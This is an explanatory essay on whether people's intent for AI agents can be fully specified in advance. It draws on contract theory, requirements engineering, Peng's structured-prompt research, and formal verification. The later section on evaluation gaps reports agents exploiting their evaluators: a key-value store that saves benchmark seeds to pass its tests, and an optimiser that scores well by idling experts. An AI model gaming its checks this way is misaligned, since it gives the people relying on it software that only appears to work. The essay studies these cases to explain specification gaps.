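# Can human intent given to AI agents ever be fully specified in advance?

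## What it would mean to specify intent completely

People now use AI agents to take actions on their behalf, such as buying things, writing code or sending messages. For example, someone might ask an agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. This example is slightly trimmed from the documentation of AP2, a protocol for payments that agents make. Could the person write this request so fully that the agent never has to guess or come back with a question? Lawyers have long asked the same about contracts, and software engineers about the documents that tell them what to build.

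The order gives a quantity, a price limit and a rule for ranking the seats, but it does not plainly settle several situations that could plausibly arise once the sale opens. The agent may have to choose between third-row seats at the far left, with half the stage out of sight, and centre seats twenty rows back. Two single seats may be free near the front, while the nearest adjacent pair is much further away. A resale site may have better seats than the box office, just under the limit. One good pair may cost $960 before the seller adds $90 in fees. The promoter may also move the show to a Tuesday while the agent is still comparing seats.

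The *user* is the person whose wish the agent has to carry out. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) defines *intent* as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the agent is to bring about. The tickets either meet that condition or fail it, whatever the user wrote down beforehand. A *specification* is any recorded statement of intent, from a single sentence to a formal document, so the ticket order is one. A *mandate* is an authorisation that the user gives before the agent acts, stating what the agent may do and within what limits. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, for instance, a user who will be away approves a set of constraints and the agent completes the purchase within them. A *clarification* is a question the agent asks, before or during the work, about what the user wants.

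### Complete with respect to what

A complete specification identifies, for every choice the agent could face in the task, which options the user would accept. It can leave several options open. For example, "any two adjacent seats in the first ten rows" is enough to specify the seats if the user would be happy with any such pair. But an instruction can cover every choice and still be incomplete if it selects options the user would reject. Read literally, "as close to the main stage as possible" means choosing between side and central seats by distance alone. If the closest seats are behind a loudspeaker tower and the user would be dismayed to sit there, the instruction selects the wrong seats.

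In economics, the ideal of complete specification is the *complete contingent contract*. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), such a contract fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and so secures the behaviour the other party wants in all of them. Their example of a contract that only looks complete is an offer of $200 for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday. The offer specifies quantity, price and date, but the parties do not mean that the farmer owes peas after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer owes $200 for rotten ones.

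The definition is hard to meet because it covers "every choice the agent could face". *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework that grades the abilities of agents, gives the top level on one of its scales to an agent that talks with the user until the goal is "fully specified". For "book a flight", that agent finds out the origin, destination, time, airline and class. Those answers are enough to complete a booking form, but they leave open whether the user would accept a six-hour layover or pay extra for a suitcase.

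Software requirements raise the same problem. In *Are my requirements complete?*, Meyer (2019) asks what requirements are supposed to be complete with respect to. Checking that a document covers everything people want from a system would take a fuller description of what they want, then a way to check that description, and so on without end. In *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, Zowghi and Gervasi (2003) distinguish internal from external completeness. A document is internally complete when it has no undefined terms and no entries marked "to be determined", which a careful reader can verify from the document itself. It is externally complete when no necessary information is missing, which can't be verified from the document alone. They consider absolute completeness impossible to define or measure, since "the only truly complete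 specification of something would be the thing itself", which leaves only completeness relative to a set of goals.

An instruction can only be complete relative to a particular set of situations. An order for concert tickets with a ranked list of seating blocks may be complete relative to the seat map on the morning of the sale, but it would still be badly incomplete relative to everything that could happen to the concert before it takes place.

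### Three kinds of open detail

A gap in an instruction is not always a fault. Ram and colleagues, who built a scheme to classify 198 interactive AI systems, distinguish three situations in which a user has left a detail open.

A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. Suppose seats 14 and 15 are free and so are 16 and 17, in the same row at the same price. The user does not care which pair they get, and an agent that stops to ask may lose both pairs while it waits.

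An *underexpressed* detail is one the user has decided on but not conveyed. For example, two people who go to a concert together usually want to sit together. If the user leaves this out because it seems obvious, an agent that buys two excellent seats at opposite ends of a row has still got it wrong. The user's intent is complete here; as Ram and colleagues put it, the gap lies in its expression.

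A detail is *indeterminate* when the user cares about it but has not yet formed a preference. For example, someone who has never been inside the hall may not yet have formed a preference between a seat near the stage at a bad angle and one further back with a full view. Seeing a photograph from each seat leads them to form one, which nobody could have known beforehand.

Only underexpressed and indeterminate details are defects, because only there can a reasonable choice by the agent leave the user dissatisfied. Better writing fixes an underexpressed detail, as adding the word "together" does. It can't fix an indeterminate detail, because the user has not yet decided what they want and needs an occasion to do so. A question such as "Side or centre?" can help with both kinds, since it prompts the user either to state a preference they already have or to start forming one.

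The kind of underspecification depends more on the user than on the wording. The choice between a side and a centre seat is indeterminate for a newcomer, underexpressed for a regular who always sits in the middle, and underconstrained for somebody who only wants to hear the music. The order doesn't mention seat position in any of these cases, so an agent with nothing else to go on cannot tell them apart.

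Philosophers use the "small improvement argument" to distinguish indifference from indecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Raz was writing about value, but an older version of the argument concerns preference, which is what matters for an agent. For a user who will not rank either the side seats or the central ones higher, the test is to take $10 off the price of the side seats. An indifferent user would now choose the side seats, so a user who is still torn was not indifferent, and the agent was not entitled to choose at random.

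The test rules out a tie, but philosophers disagree about what explains the hesitation instead. Some hold that one option may really be better and the person doesn't know it. Others attribute the hesitation to vagueness in expressions such as "at least as good as". If the torn concertgoer has a ranking but cannot access it, the detail seems underexpressed after all, so the two defects are less distinct than their definitions suggest. This makes little difference to the agent on the morning of the sale, because it cannot find the answer in the order in either case.

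### Existence, cost and knowledge

"Intent can be fully specified" may mean that a complete specification exists: for every choice in the set, there is a fact about which options the user would accept. This is false if even one detail is indeterminate when the specification is written. The answers the user would give on seeing the options may not fill that gap, because they can depend on which options the user sees. Ram and colleagues observe that when a user picks among candidates offered by a system, other candidates would have led the user to want something else. In that case, there is no single list of answers to write down.

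Specifying intent completely may also mean that someone could write the specification with a manageable amount of effort. The rules of chess determine every position that can arise, so a complete plan of play exists, with a reply to every move, but nobody could write it out. The statistician Leonard Savage also used chess as an example when he considered planning for every contingency in advance. His son quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) as saying that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" on that principle, or to play a game of chess.

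Buying concert tickets is closer to the picnic example. Five open details with three options each make 243 different purchases, and the details interact, since a side seat may be fine at $150 but unacceptable at $480. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the cost of thinking a case through and drafting a term for it among the standard reasons why contracts stay incomplete. They distinguish this from cases that nobody imagined and cases that nobody can describe without ambiguity.

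Specifying intent completely may also mean that someone could know the specification is complete. A user might add a dozen lines to the ticket order and, by luck or long experience, cover every choice the agent could meet, but nothing in the order would show that it did. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing clauses on the page, but a missing clause isn't there to be read. This is probably why incompleteness has a reputation, as Zowghi and Gervasi report, as the hardest flaw in a specification to detect. Meyer concedes that in software one can never be sure of not having forgotten something that somebody wanted. After the concert, the user can confirm that the order covered whatever did come up, but still can't know whether it covered everything that could have.

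An argument for one of these claims is not an argument for the others. Proving that drafting takes a lot of work doesn't settle whether the answers exist, and a form can have every field filled in and still have too few fields.

### An incomplete order and a disobeyed one

Some failures don't come from incomplete instructions. If the agent pays $1,400 for the tickets, it has broken a clear limit, and a more detailed order would not have helped. More detail would have helped if the agent pays $980 for two seats behind a pillar, because it has met every condition in the order but the order left out the view. The pair with the $90 in fees is harder to classify, because whether $1,050 at the checkout breaks the limit depends on what the user meant by $1,000.

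*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the two failures separately. It ran agents on 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, giving them either a full instruction or one of six degraded versions, for a total of 20,160 runs. It scored every run against the constraints in the full instruction, including any the agent had not received. Agents followed the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instruction stated them all, 46.6% when it left the scope of a constraint ambiguous, and 4.7% when it omitted the constraint. They finished the task about as often without the constraint (77.5% of runs) as with the full instruction (77.0%), but none of the tasks finished without it met the constraints the user was assumed to want.

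The 4.7% probably overstates the everyday risk, since the researchers had given the agents tools they could use to break the constraints. Even so, when agents had a rule in front of them on these tasks, they broke it in just over 1% of runs, so disobedience explains very little of the drop.

### Two positions

On one view, intent can be specified completely in the right format. *Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) develops this view formally. Peng assumes that the user has a goal before writing anything and that, for practical purposes, the goal can be represented by a finite number of dimensions, such as what, why, who, when and how much, each weighted for the task. A prompt that covers every dimension relevant to the task captures all of that intent. If the prompt omits something particular to the user, the model can only fill the gap with a generic guess. Peng counts this as the user's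 failure to encode the intent, which a better model would not fix. The theory covers only single exchanges in which a model produces text, and Peng leaves agents that use tools to later work. *ADEPTS* also holds that a goal can be fully specified, but relies on conversation to get there. On this view, the ticket order is just too short, and once it includes lines on sightlines, adjacent seats, resale, fees and a change of date, the agent can start work without further questions.

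On the other view, instructions need only be good enough to start from, with room to ask questions and make changes, because no text written beforehand should be expected to settle everything. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on common misunderstandings about software requirements, adopts an older term, the "completeness fallacy". Requirements evolve along with the software, so their completeness is partial, though it should be sufficient. Similarly, in decision theory, Savage meant his theory of rational choice only for "small worlds", in which a person can consider every eventuality before acting. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Those who take this view of agents also point to ordinary conversation, where people reach an understanding step by step and repair it as they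 go. They would have the agent buy at once if it found two adjacent central seats near the front under the price limit, but send the user two photographs and a question if the choice was between side and centre.

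## The claim that a structured format can carry a whole intent

*Intent Signal Theory* is the most developed argument that a prompt can contain everything the user wants. Peng has also designed a format for such prompts, 5W3H, which has eight fields: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a report on competition in China's electric car industry. The "why" field is a decision about entering the market, and "who" is senior executives who know the car business. "How much" is 2,000 words in five sections, with ten data points. "How it should feel" is professional and data-driven, without investment advice. Software turns the fields into ordinary prose and sends that to the model. A user who typed only "analyse China's electric car market"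 would leave the model to guess nearly all of this.

### How the theory works

Peng distinguishes the goal in the user's head (the latent intent) from a structured description of it that somebody could write down and score an output against (the proxy). The prompt and the model's output complete the chain:

latent intent → proxy → prompt → output

Part of the intent can be lost at each step. In Peng's example, a user with business clients in mind asks for a competitive analysis of "our product" and gets a polished one about the consumer market. The analysis fits the prompt because the prompt never mentioned business clients.

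The theory assumes that an intent exists before the user expresses it and that its proxy divides into a finite list of weighted dimensions. Peng treats both assumptions as modelling commitments, not self-evident truths. Details the user hasn't decided cast doubt on the first, and situations that nobody imagined cast doubt on the second.

*Encoding loss* is the share of the weighted list that the prompt leaves out:

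L = 1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of dimension i (the weights add up to one), and mᵢ is 1 if the prompt includes that dimension and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four things matter about a report: its topic (0.4), its readers (0.3), its length (0.2) and its tone (0.1). A user who specifies only the topic and the tone covers 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 of the total weight, so the loss is 0.5. Specifying the topic and the readers instead would lower the loss to 0.3, although two fields would still be empty. The loss is zero when the prompt covers all four.

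The model can guess some of what is missing, so a loss of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the output will be wrong. Peng calls a dimension *public* if the model can predict the user's answer from its training, and *private* if the answer is particular to the user. Travel guides usually cover the main sights, so a user who wants them doesn't need to say so. But a model couldn't infer from its training that this report is for the board of a company that sells to other businesses. It will probably write for a generic reader instead, and the result will look complete. The model will have treated the user's choice of reader as underconstrained when it was underexpressed.

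### The theorem of irreversible loss

Peng's central result, the theorem of irreversible intent loss, concerns private details that a prompt omits. It has three premises:

- The model has only the prompt and its training to go on, with no memory of the user, no earlier conversation and nothing it can look up.
- The prompt leaves out some dimension of the intent. Call the user's answer on that dimension v.
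- The answer is private, so the rest of the prompt and the model's training reveal almost nothing about it.

The privacy premise can be stated using *mutual information*, I(X; Y), which measures how much you learn about X by observing Y and is zero if the two are independent. If P is the prompt as written and M is what the model learnt in training, the premise is that I(v; P, M) ≈ 0.

The conclusion then follows from the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory. If you work out Z from Y alone, Z can't contain more information about X than Y did. The model works out its output, O, from the prompt and its training alone, so

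I(v; O) ≤ I(v; P, M) ≈ 0.

The output therefore contains almost no information about what the user wanted in that respect. Suppose a report could be for any of eight equally likely audiences and the prompt doesn't indicate which. Identifying the right one takes three bits of information that the model doesn't have. It will pick the right audience one time in eight, and a much larger model with the same information will do no better.

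The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the privacy premise. If nothing available to the model bears on v, its output won't either. Which details are private is an empirical question, and the answer changes with the model. Peng expects better models to guess more of these details, though never the ones that are truly particular to one person.

The theorem also concerns only what happens when a prompt leaves something out, so it doesn't show that a prompt with every field filled in leaves nothing out. The loss formula can't show this either, because it compares the prompt with the proxy and not with the intent. In the concert ticket example, if the proxy consists of the number of seats, the price limit and the distance from the stage, the order covers all three and its loss is zero, but the agent can still buy two seats behind a pillar.

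The data processing inequality counts against the form. If the user writes the prompt from the proxy, as in Peng's chain, the prompt can't contain more information about the intent than the proxy does. Any private detail the eight fields miss is then as unrecoverable as one the user didn't fill in.

The formula also gives any entry full credit, since mᵢ is 1 whether the entry is precise, vague or wrong. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, includes a complete form for a five-day guide to New York. Its "who" entry lists first-time and returning tourists, solo travellers, couples, families with older children and small groups of friends, which excludes hardly anyone. The formula scores that entry the same as "my mother, who is 78 and uses a wheelchair".

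The theorem depends just as much on its premise about what information the model has. Peng states that it doesn't apply to multi-turn conversations, or to a model that can consult a stored user profile or retrieve documents. If the model asks who the report is for and the user replies, the model has v and the theorem no longer limits it. A filled-in field supplies the same information earlier. So the theorem shows that the user has to provide private details somehow, which supports asking questions as much as it supports fuller forms. Preferring the form requires a further reason, such as that users can foresee which details will matter, or that questions are too burdensome.

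### The experiments on forms

Peng cites four experiments to support the theory. In the earliest, from Peng's paper introducing the format, three models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi) each received 60 tasks on business, technology and travel. Each task came in three versions: a short sentence, a form in raw JSON, and a form in prose. This produced 540 outputs, all in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 then rated how well each output served the user's likely purpose, on a scale from 1 to 5 that Peng calls goal alignment. Outputs averaged 4.34 for the short sentences, 4.09 for the raw JSON and 4.61 for the prose forms.

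Scores for business tasks rose most, from 3.82 with a sentence to 4.50 with a prose form. One task was to design an experiment on psychological training for firefighters. The sentence alone produced a template that would have suited any field. The form specified a team of 25, three 60-minute sessions a week and a budget of ¥80,000, and the output included a budget breakdown and a sample size calculation. Scores for travel tasks fell from 4.80 with the sentence to 4.53 with the form. Peng concludes that people should use the format selectively, for requests that could mean many different things.

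*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) extended the comparison to English and Japanese, bringing the total to 2,160 outputs, including the original 540. It also added an AI-expanded form, in which a model takes the user's sentence as the "what" field and fills in the other seven. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) then covered 3,240 outputs from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again in three languages. The average goal alignment scores were as follows.

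| Experiment | One sentence | Hand-written form | AI-expanded form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,160 outputs: Chinese | 4.34 | 4.61 | 4.49 |
| 2,160 outputs: English | 4.49 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| 2,160 outputs: Japanese | 4.64 | 4.44 | 4.39 |
| 3,240 outputs: all languages | 4.46 | 4.68 | 4.93 |

In the 2,160-output experiment, the plain sentence scored higher than both kinds of form in English and Japanese. The comparison was not quite fair to the forms, because the judge checked a form's output against everything in the form but had to guess what a plain sentence was for. The outputs from plain sentences were also sampled with more randomness. Even so, these scores are hard to reconcile with Peng's summary in the theory paper that the advantage of structure "survives translation across three languages".

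The theory paper also says 5W3H outperforms two rival formats, CO-STAR (six fields) and RISEN (five), on "fidelity-sensitive dimensions". But the 3,240-output experiment that compared them reports only goal alignment, on which both rivals scored very slightly higher than 5W3H, at 4.98 each. Peng points out that with scores this close to the maximum, the test may be unable to distinguish the formats. Either way, the comparison gives no evidence that a user needs all eight of 5W3H's fields.

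Adding fields can even make results worse. GPT-4o scored 4.60 when given AI-expanded forms in Japanese, compared with 4.95 when given a single sentence. Its scores fell on the business and technical tasks, where it didn't carry out everything specified in the form.

### Why AI-expanded forms scored so well

AI-expanded forms scored about as well as hand-written ones in the 2,160-output experiment and better in the 3,240-output one. The model that filled in the seven fields had only the user's sentence and its own training to work from, so by Peng's theorem it could not have added any private details. If the hand-written forms contained such details and the scores depended on them, the AI-expanded forms should have scored worse.

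The scores most likely depended very little on private details. Peng made up many of the tasks for the experiments, such as "Write a Tokyo travel guide", which had no real traveller with a budget or a bad knee behind it. Peng also didn't write down an intent for each task before preparing the prompts. In the 2,160-output experiment, the judge checked each output against the form used to produce it, so a model that followed invented details could score as well as one that followed real ones. In the 3,240-output experiment, the judge received the original sentence and estimated the user's likely intent, and an AI-expanded form contains the same kind of estimate. Peng lists the lack of an independent record of intent as a limitation in all three papers.

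The forms may still have helped by spelling out public details. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest scores with plain sentences, gained 1.01 points from AI-expanded forms, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.22. We would expect this difference if the forms mostly supplied details that a stronger model works out for itself. But Claude also started closer to the top of the scale, so it had less room to improve.

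For one of the studies, in the 3,240-output paper, Peng recruited 50 real users who each brought their own task. They tried it with a single sentence, then with an AI-expanded form, then with the same form after editing it. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 3.66 to 4.04 out of 5. Everyone followed the same order, so practice and familiarity with the task probably explain part of the rise, as Peng acknowledges. But these users did have private details to add, and 68% changed at least one field the AI had filled in.

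Peng suggests that when a prompt is ambiguous, the AI could draft a form for the user to review, which would turn 5W3H into a "clarification interface". Letting someone correct a draft is a way of asking what they want. With the forms, the average number of follow-up rounds fell from 4.05 to 1.62, but 40% of the users still needed two or more.

### When the model judge and the human raters disagreed

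The remaining experiment, with 2,880 outputs, comes closest to testing the loss formula. Peng took complete forms for 30 tasks and removed one field at a time, always keeping "what". DeepSeek-V3 scored every output once as a whole and once field by field, using the complete form as the reference. Of the Chinese outputs, 25.7% got full marks as a whole despite clearly falling short of the form, as did 58.6% of the English ones. Two people then rated 25 of these outputs. Their average rating was 3.12, while DeepSeek-V3 had given every one 5.0.

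Peng takes this to confirm that overall scores hide lost intent. They probably do hide some, but the model judge also scored outputs from complete forms about a point higher than the human raters did, averaging 4.90 against their 3.90. That difference, which appeared even when no field was missing, accounts for more than half of the 1.88-point gap.

The two raters' overall scores also agreed no more often than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa of 0.006). The rater who already knew the 5W3H format gave an average of 4.20 to ten outputs from complete forms and 2.40 to ten that the model judge had marked low. The other rater, who had never seen the format, gave both groups an average of 3.60. With ten outputs in each group, this difference could be luck, but it could also mean that people who know the format reward outputs for resembling it.

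Removing a field did less damage than the theory suggests. Peng predicted that it would lower fidelity to the complete form, but the data supported this in only 17% of the comparisons in Chinese, 22% in Japanese and none in English. Where Peng classed the missing field as private, fidelity fell by an average of 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half of an average field's share of the score in an eight-field form. One reason is that outputs often got partial credit for a plausible default. In travel tasks without the "where" field, for example, outputs passed Peng's test for a successful recovery 85% of the time, although two models that labelled the fields in advance had marked the answer as predictable in only 10% of cases.

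The exact weights hardly mattered either. In a smaller test on three Chinese models, giving every field the same weight worked as well as weights chosen for the task (0.99 and 0.97 for fidelity). Scores dropped substantially, to 0.75, only when Peng swapped the weights of the most and least important fields. People filling in such a form therefore don't need to know precisely how much each field matters, but the test didn't cover fields missing from the form.

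Peng is the sole author of the theory and of all four experimental papers, and co-founded a company that develops software for writing structured prompts. In the 3,240-output paper, Peng reports "no independent third-party involvement in any stage", from designing the format to analysing the results. Peng discloses these interests and has published the data and code, so others could check the work. In the theory paper, from May 2026, Peng states that nobody has independently replicated the findings and describes the experiments as grounding evidence, not definitive validation. No outside replication appears to have been published since.

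### Specification-first software development

Many software developers also want a specification to be written first and AI to generate the code from it. Their case doesn't depend on Peng's theory, and they mostly don't promise that the specification will be complete.

Sean Grove, who worked on alignment research at OpenAI, came closest to promising that a structured format can carry a whole intent. He did so in a 2025 talk, which AI Engineer's *Specifications Are the New Code* reproduces in full. Grove complained that people who program by prompting keep the generated code and throw the prompt away, which he compared to shredding the source code and storing the compiled program. He said the scarce skill of the future is writing specifications that "fully capture the intent and values". He was describing a skill worth mastering, and didn't say that anyone had written such a specification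 or how they would know if they had.

The rest of the talk is more cautious. Grove's main example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company wants its models to behave. He said nuance can be very hard to express even in careful language, which is why each clause came with test prompts showing difficult cases. He compared specifications to the US Constitution, where a case sometimes "falls through" and judges have to work out how the law applies. He also imagined a writing tool that finds ambiguities and asks the author to clarify them. He added that people who realise they never told an agent what they wanted may never have fully understood it themselves.

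Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, favors written specifications mainly because they keep earlier requirements available when software changes. He told Software Engineering Radio (2026) that when Amazon's teams built software prompt by prompt, the AI would add a feature and undo earlier work, as if it had forgotten the old requirements. The company's coding tool, Kiro, can also turn parts of a specification into automatic tests. Brooker says a specification should be "as crisp as it needs to be" and "isn't a static artifact". Developers revise it after customers have tried the software and asked for something different. He compares checking on the AI's progress to riding in a self-driving taxi, where passengers look out of the window to see whether they are going the right way and may decide during the journey to go somewhere else.

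Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, describe specification-first tools from Microsoft and GitHub as part of a move from one-off prompts to specifications that persist. They treat how far to refine an intent before handing over the work as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Their running example is an order system that marks orders as active or cancelled and needs a new status, "expired", for orders the customer didn't pay for in time. Agents can quickly add the status throughout the code, but someone still has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after the order has expired, and what an older version of the software should do with a status it doesn't recognise. A developer could fill in all eight of Peng's fields for this change without thinking of either question.

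## Formal specifications and what they are complete about

Unlike a form meant for every kind of task, a form for one narrow kind of request can show which details of a particular task it leaves out, because its designers know what the answer depends on. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes such a system, which sales staff at Apple used for about two years to ask how products were selling in shops. The staff couldn't read database queries, so they couldn't spot a wrong figure. Wu's team therefore let language models help with the conversation but kept them out of the step that produced the numbers.

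### Requests that a program can check

The system had a few thousand question templates with slots, such as "What are the [product] sales by [class of store] in [city]?" A user who typed only "sales" left most slots empty, so the system asked for more detail. When the user added "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton", every slot was full. The system then restated the question in ordinary words, waited for the user to confirm it, and used fixed rules to turn it into a database query.

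A program can also detect a request that asks for too much. Some shops in Wu's example are both "premium-tier" and "standard authorised". Suppose the premium shops sold 300 phones and the standard ones 500, and both figures include 100 phones sold by shops in both classes. A user who asks for total sales across the two classes could get 800, which counts those 100 phones twice, or 700, which counts them once. The system detected the overlap and asked the user to query one class at a time. If no template fitted a request, it declined and suggested questions it could answer. Wu calls this *structural abstention*. The system refuses because it cannot represent the request, so it doesn't need to estimate its confidence.

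Completeness can be checked here, but only against the template. If a manager wants sales after returns and the template counts sales before returns, the figure will be wrong even though every slot is filled. Wu acknowledges that an error in a template is a "silent bug" and that users may confirm a question carelessly. In financial reports the real ambiguity is often the accounting basis, and Wu warns that a confirmation that omits the basis is worse than none because it gives false assurance.

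This design limits the system to questions that somebody has written a template for. Wu gives no accuracy figures, and the team never measured what share of requests the system answered, asked about or declined. By the end of the project, the team was moving to an agent that wrote its own queries. That agent could handle more questions, but nothing flagged its wrong answers.

### From a single test to a whole program

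Most software can't work from a list of templates. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating an informal request into specifications a computer can check. These range from tests, which give the right output for one input, to complete descriptions from which a tool can generate the program. In between are *code contracts*, conditions the computer checks while the program runs, and *logical contracts*, conditions a verifier tries to prove for every possible input before it runs.

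Suppose you want a program that sorts numbers. You could write a test: given [3, 1, 2], it should return [1, 2, 3]. A program that always returns [1, 2, 3] would pass. A contract can cover every input:

*The output is in ascending order.*

But an empty list is in ascending order, since it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A program that throws away its input and returns nothing satisfies the contract, as does one that always returns [7, 8]. You can exclude both by adding a second condition:

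*The output is a permutation of the input.*

The output must now contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For [3, 1, 2], the only valid output is [1, 2, 3]. Two ascending lists with the same contents must be identical, so the specification's two lines determine the output for every list of numbers, and there are infinitely many such lists.

The two conditions leave more undecided when you sort customers by surname. Two customers called Smith can appear in either order without breaking either condition. If the list was already in order of first name, you may expect Adam Smith to stay ahead of Zoe Smith, but the conditions don't require it. They also set no time limit, so a program that takes a week can still meet them.

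Experts can miss simple omissions. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". An empty result always satisfies it, because the specification didn't also require every element the lists share to appear in the result.

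An automated check found this mistake. The check takes examples with known answers, such as [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and alters the answers, for instance to an empty list. A good specification should accept the right answer and reject the altered one. In the same evaluation, the check found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labellers had missed.

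The check still depends on somebody knowing the right answers. If you ask for a program to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], you may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one 2, or [1, 3, 4], which drops both. A contract can express either meaning equally precisely. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

*Domain-specific languages*, notations designed for one kind of program, are at the far end of Lahiri's range. A system called 3DGen uses AI agents to translate the published standards for network messages into such a language. Another tool then generates code that reads the messages, with a proof that the code matches the translated description. Researchers have used 3DGen for 20 standard formats, including the one computers use to look up web addresses.

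This is probably the strongest practical case for complete specification, since the description leaves nothing for the code generator to guess. But the description is complete only about how to read a message, not about what the software should do next. It also helps that a standards body had already debated and published the format. Few people who ask an agent for software have such a document. Without one, somebody has to make the same decisions while writing the specification, which is much of the work of programming.

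### What a proof leaves open

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, provide a framework for working out what a successful check has established. It has five parts besides the program itself:

- **Intent:** what the people responsible for the software want it to do.
- **Requirements:** what they have recorded of that intent.
- **Real world:** the conditions in which the software will actually run.
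- **Environment model:** the conditions that the developers assume or simulate.
- **Evaluator:** the tests, reviews or proofs that decide whether to accept the program.

A coding agent revises its program until the evaluator accepts it. The *evaluation gap* occurs when the evaluator wrongly accepts a program that breaks the requirements under conditions the environment model includes. The *requirement gap* is the difference between the requirements and the intent, and the *model gap* is the difference between the environment model and the real world.

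Their main example is a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent had to make one faster. The benchmark generated its test values from a starting number, or seed, so the agent's program saved the seed and recalculated each value when needed instead of storing it. The program passed every correctness test and handled about six times as many requests per second. But a shop couldn't use it to save customers' addresses, because they can't be regenerated from a seed.

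Krentsel and colleagues find both outer gaps here and recommend fixing both. The requirements didn't state that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark used predictable values where real clients would not. Unpredictable test values alone would probably have defeated this trick if the tests compared the values returned with the values supplied, so the case is better evidence of a model gap than of a requirement gap.

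Their example of an optimiser for a large language model separates the two more clearly. The optimiser was meant to spread work evenly among the model's "experts", the parts that handle different inputs, but it improved its score by sending some experts no work. This would have happened even with a perfect environment model, because the objective didn't require every expert to be in use.

Tests usually leave an evaluation gap, because they cover only some cases. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where AI systems repair real software, 7.8% of the patches that counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. A sound proof closes this gap by covering every run the environment model allows, but it takes that model and the requirements as given. Suppose the key-value store's requirement is "a read returns the value last written", and its environment model contains only the benchmark's predictable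 values. Somebody could then validly prove that the program with the seed meets the requirement.

Developers can narrow the outer gaps without proving that they have closed them. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), the paper on key-value stores, adds an adversarial auditor to the process. The resulting stores passed the original tests and any others that the adversarial search found. They still outperformed the best existing store in all 18 configurations, by up to 4.6 times. The search can reveal shortcuts but can't prove that there are none.

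### Can anyone certify that the requirements are complete?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the requirement gap as closed in an open, changing world. That would require showing that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour the responsible people would accept, in every situation that matters. The claim is about what can be known, so it leaves open whether complete requirements exist. The argument is informal, and some of its three reasons are stronger than others.

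One is that much of what people want is tacit. They can often judge a result more easily than they can state the rule they are judging it by. Few people would think to write that a store must store things, and the researchers admit that they didn't either. But the missing sentence was easy to write once somebody noticed the problem, and the researchers had wanted what it said all along. Tacit wants make a complete document hard to write and hard for its own author to check, but not impossible.

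Another reason is that people refine what they want when they see the software at work. In the researchers' example, a company's agent processes a refund of more than $1,000, and only then does the company realise that a person should approve large refunds. If the company had no view on this beforehand, nobody could have written it into the requirements, which makes this the strongest reason to doubt that intent can be fully specified in advance. But the example doesn't show that the company had no view. A manager might have answered at once if asked whether the agent should pay out $5,000 by itself. In that case the company had overlooked a situation, but its wishes hadn't changed.

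The remaining reason is that nobody can assess every run of a program in the real world. Doing so would take a description of every condition that could affect whether people accept the result, which would amount to a perfect environment model. A general rule, such as the two sorting conditions, can cover cases that nobody has listed, but somebody still has to know that the rule matches what people want in all of them. The sorting rule was complete for numbers but left something out for customers.

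The researchers also consider replacing the person with a system that predicts their judgements. Such a system could match every judgement on record and still get the next one wrong, so its predictions would not be certain. If it was usually right, though, it could still find many omissions.

Certification is still possible when people deliberately limit what they care about. The researchers' example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and starts again from 0 when the total passes 255. If correct addition is the whole intent, a computer can check all 65,536 (256 × 256) pairs of inputs, and the requirements are then provably complete for that one property. If you also care how fast the circuit runs or how hot it gets, you need further requirements, and each may have gaps.

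Many users also don't need a specification that matches their intent exactly. A company could let its agent pay refunds of up to $20 on orders from the past week and send all other requests to a person. This rule would delay many refunds the company would have paid, so it doesn't exactly match what the company wants. But it leaves the agent far fewer ways to do something unacceptable. Some remain, since one customer might make 500 claims for $19 each.

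### Smith on the word "correct"

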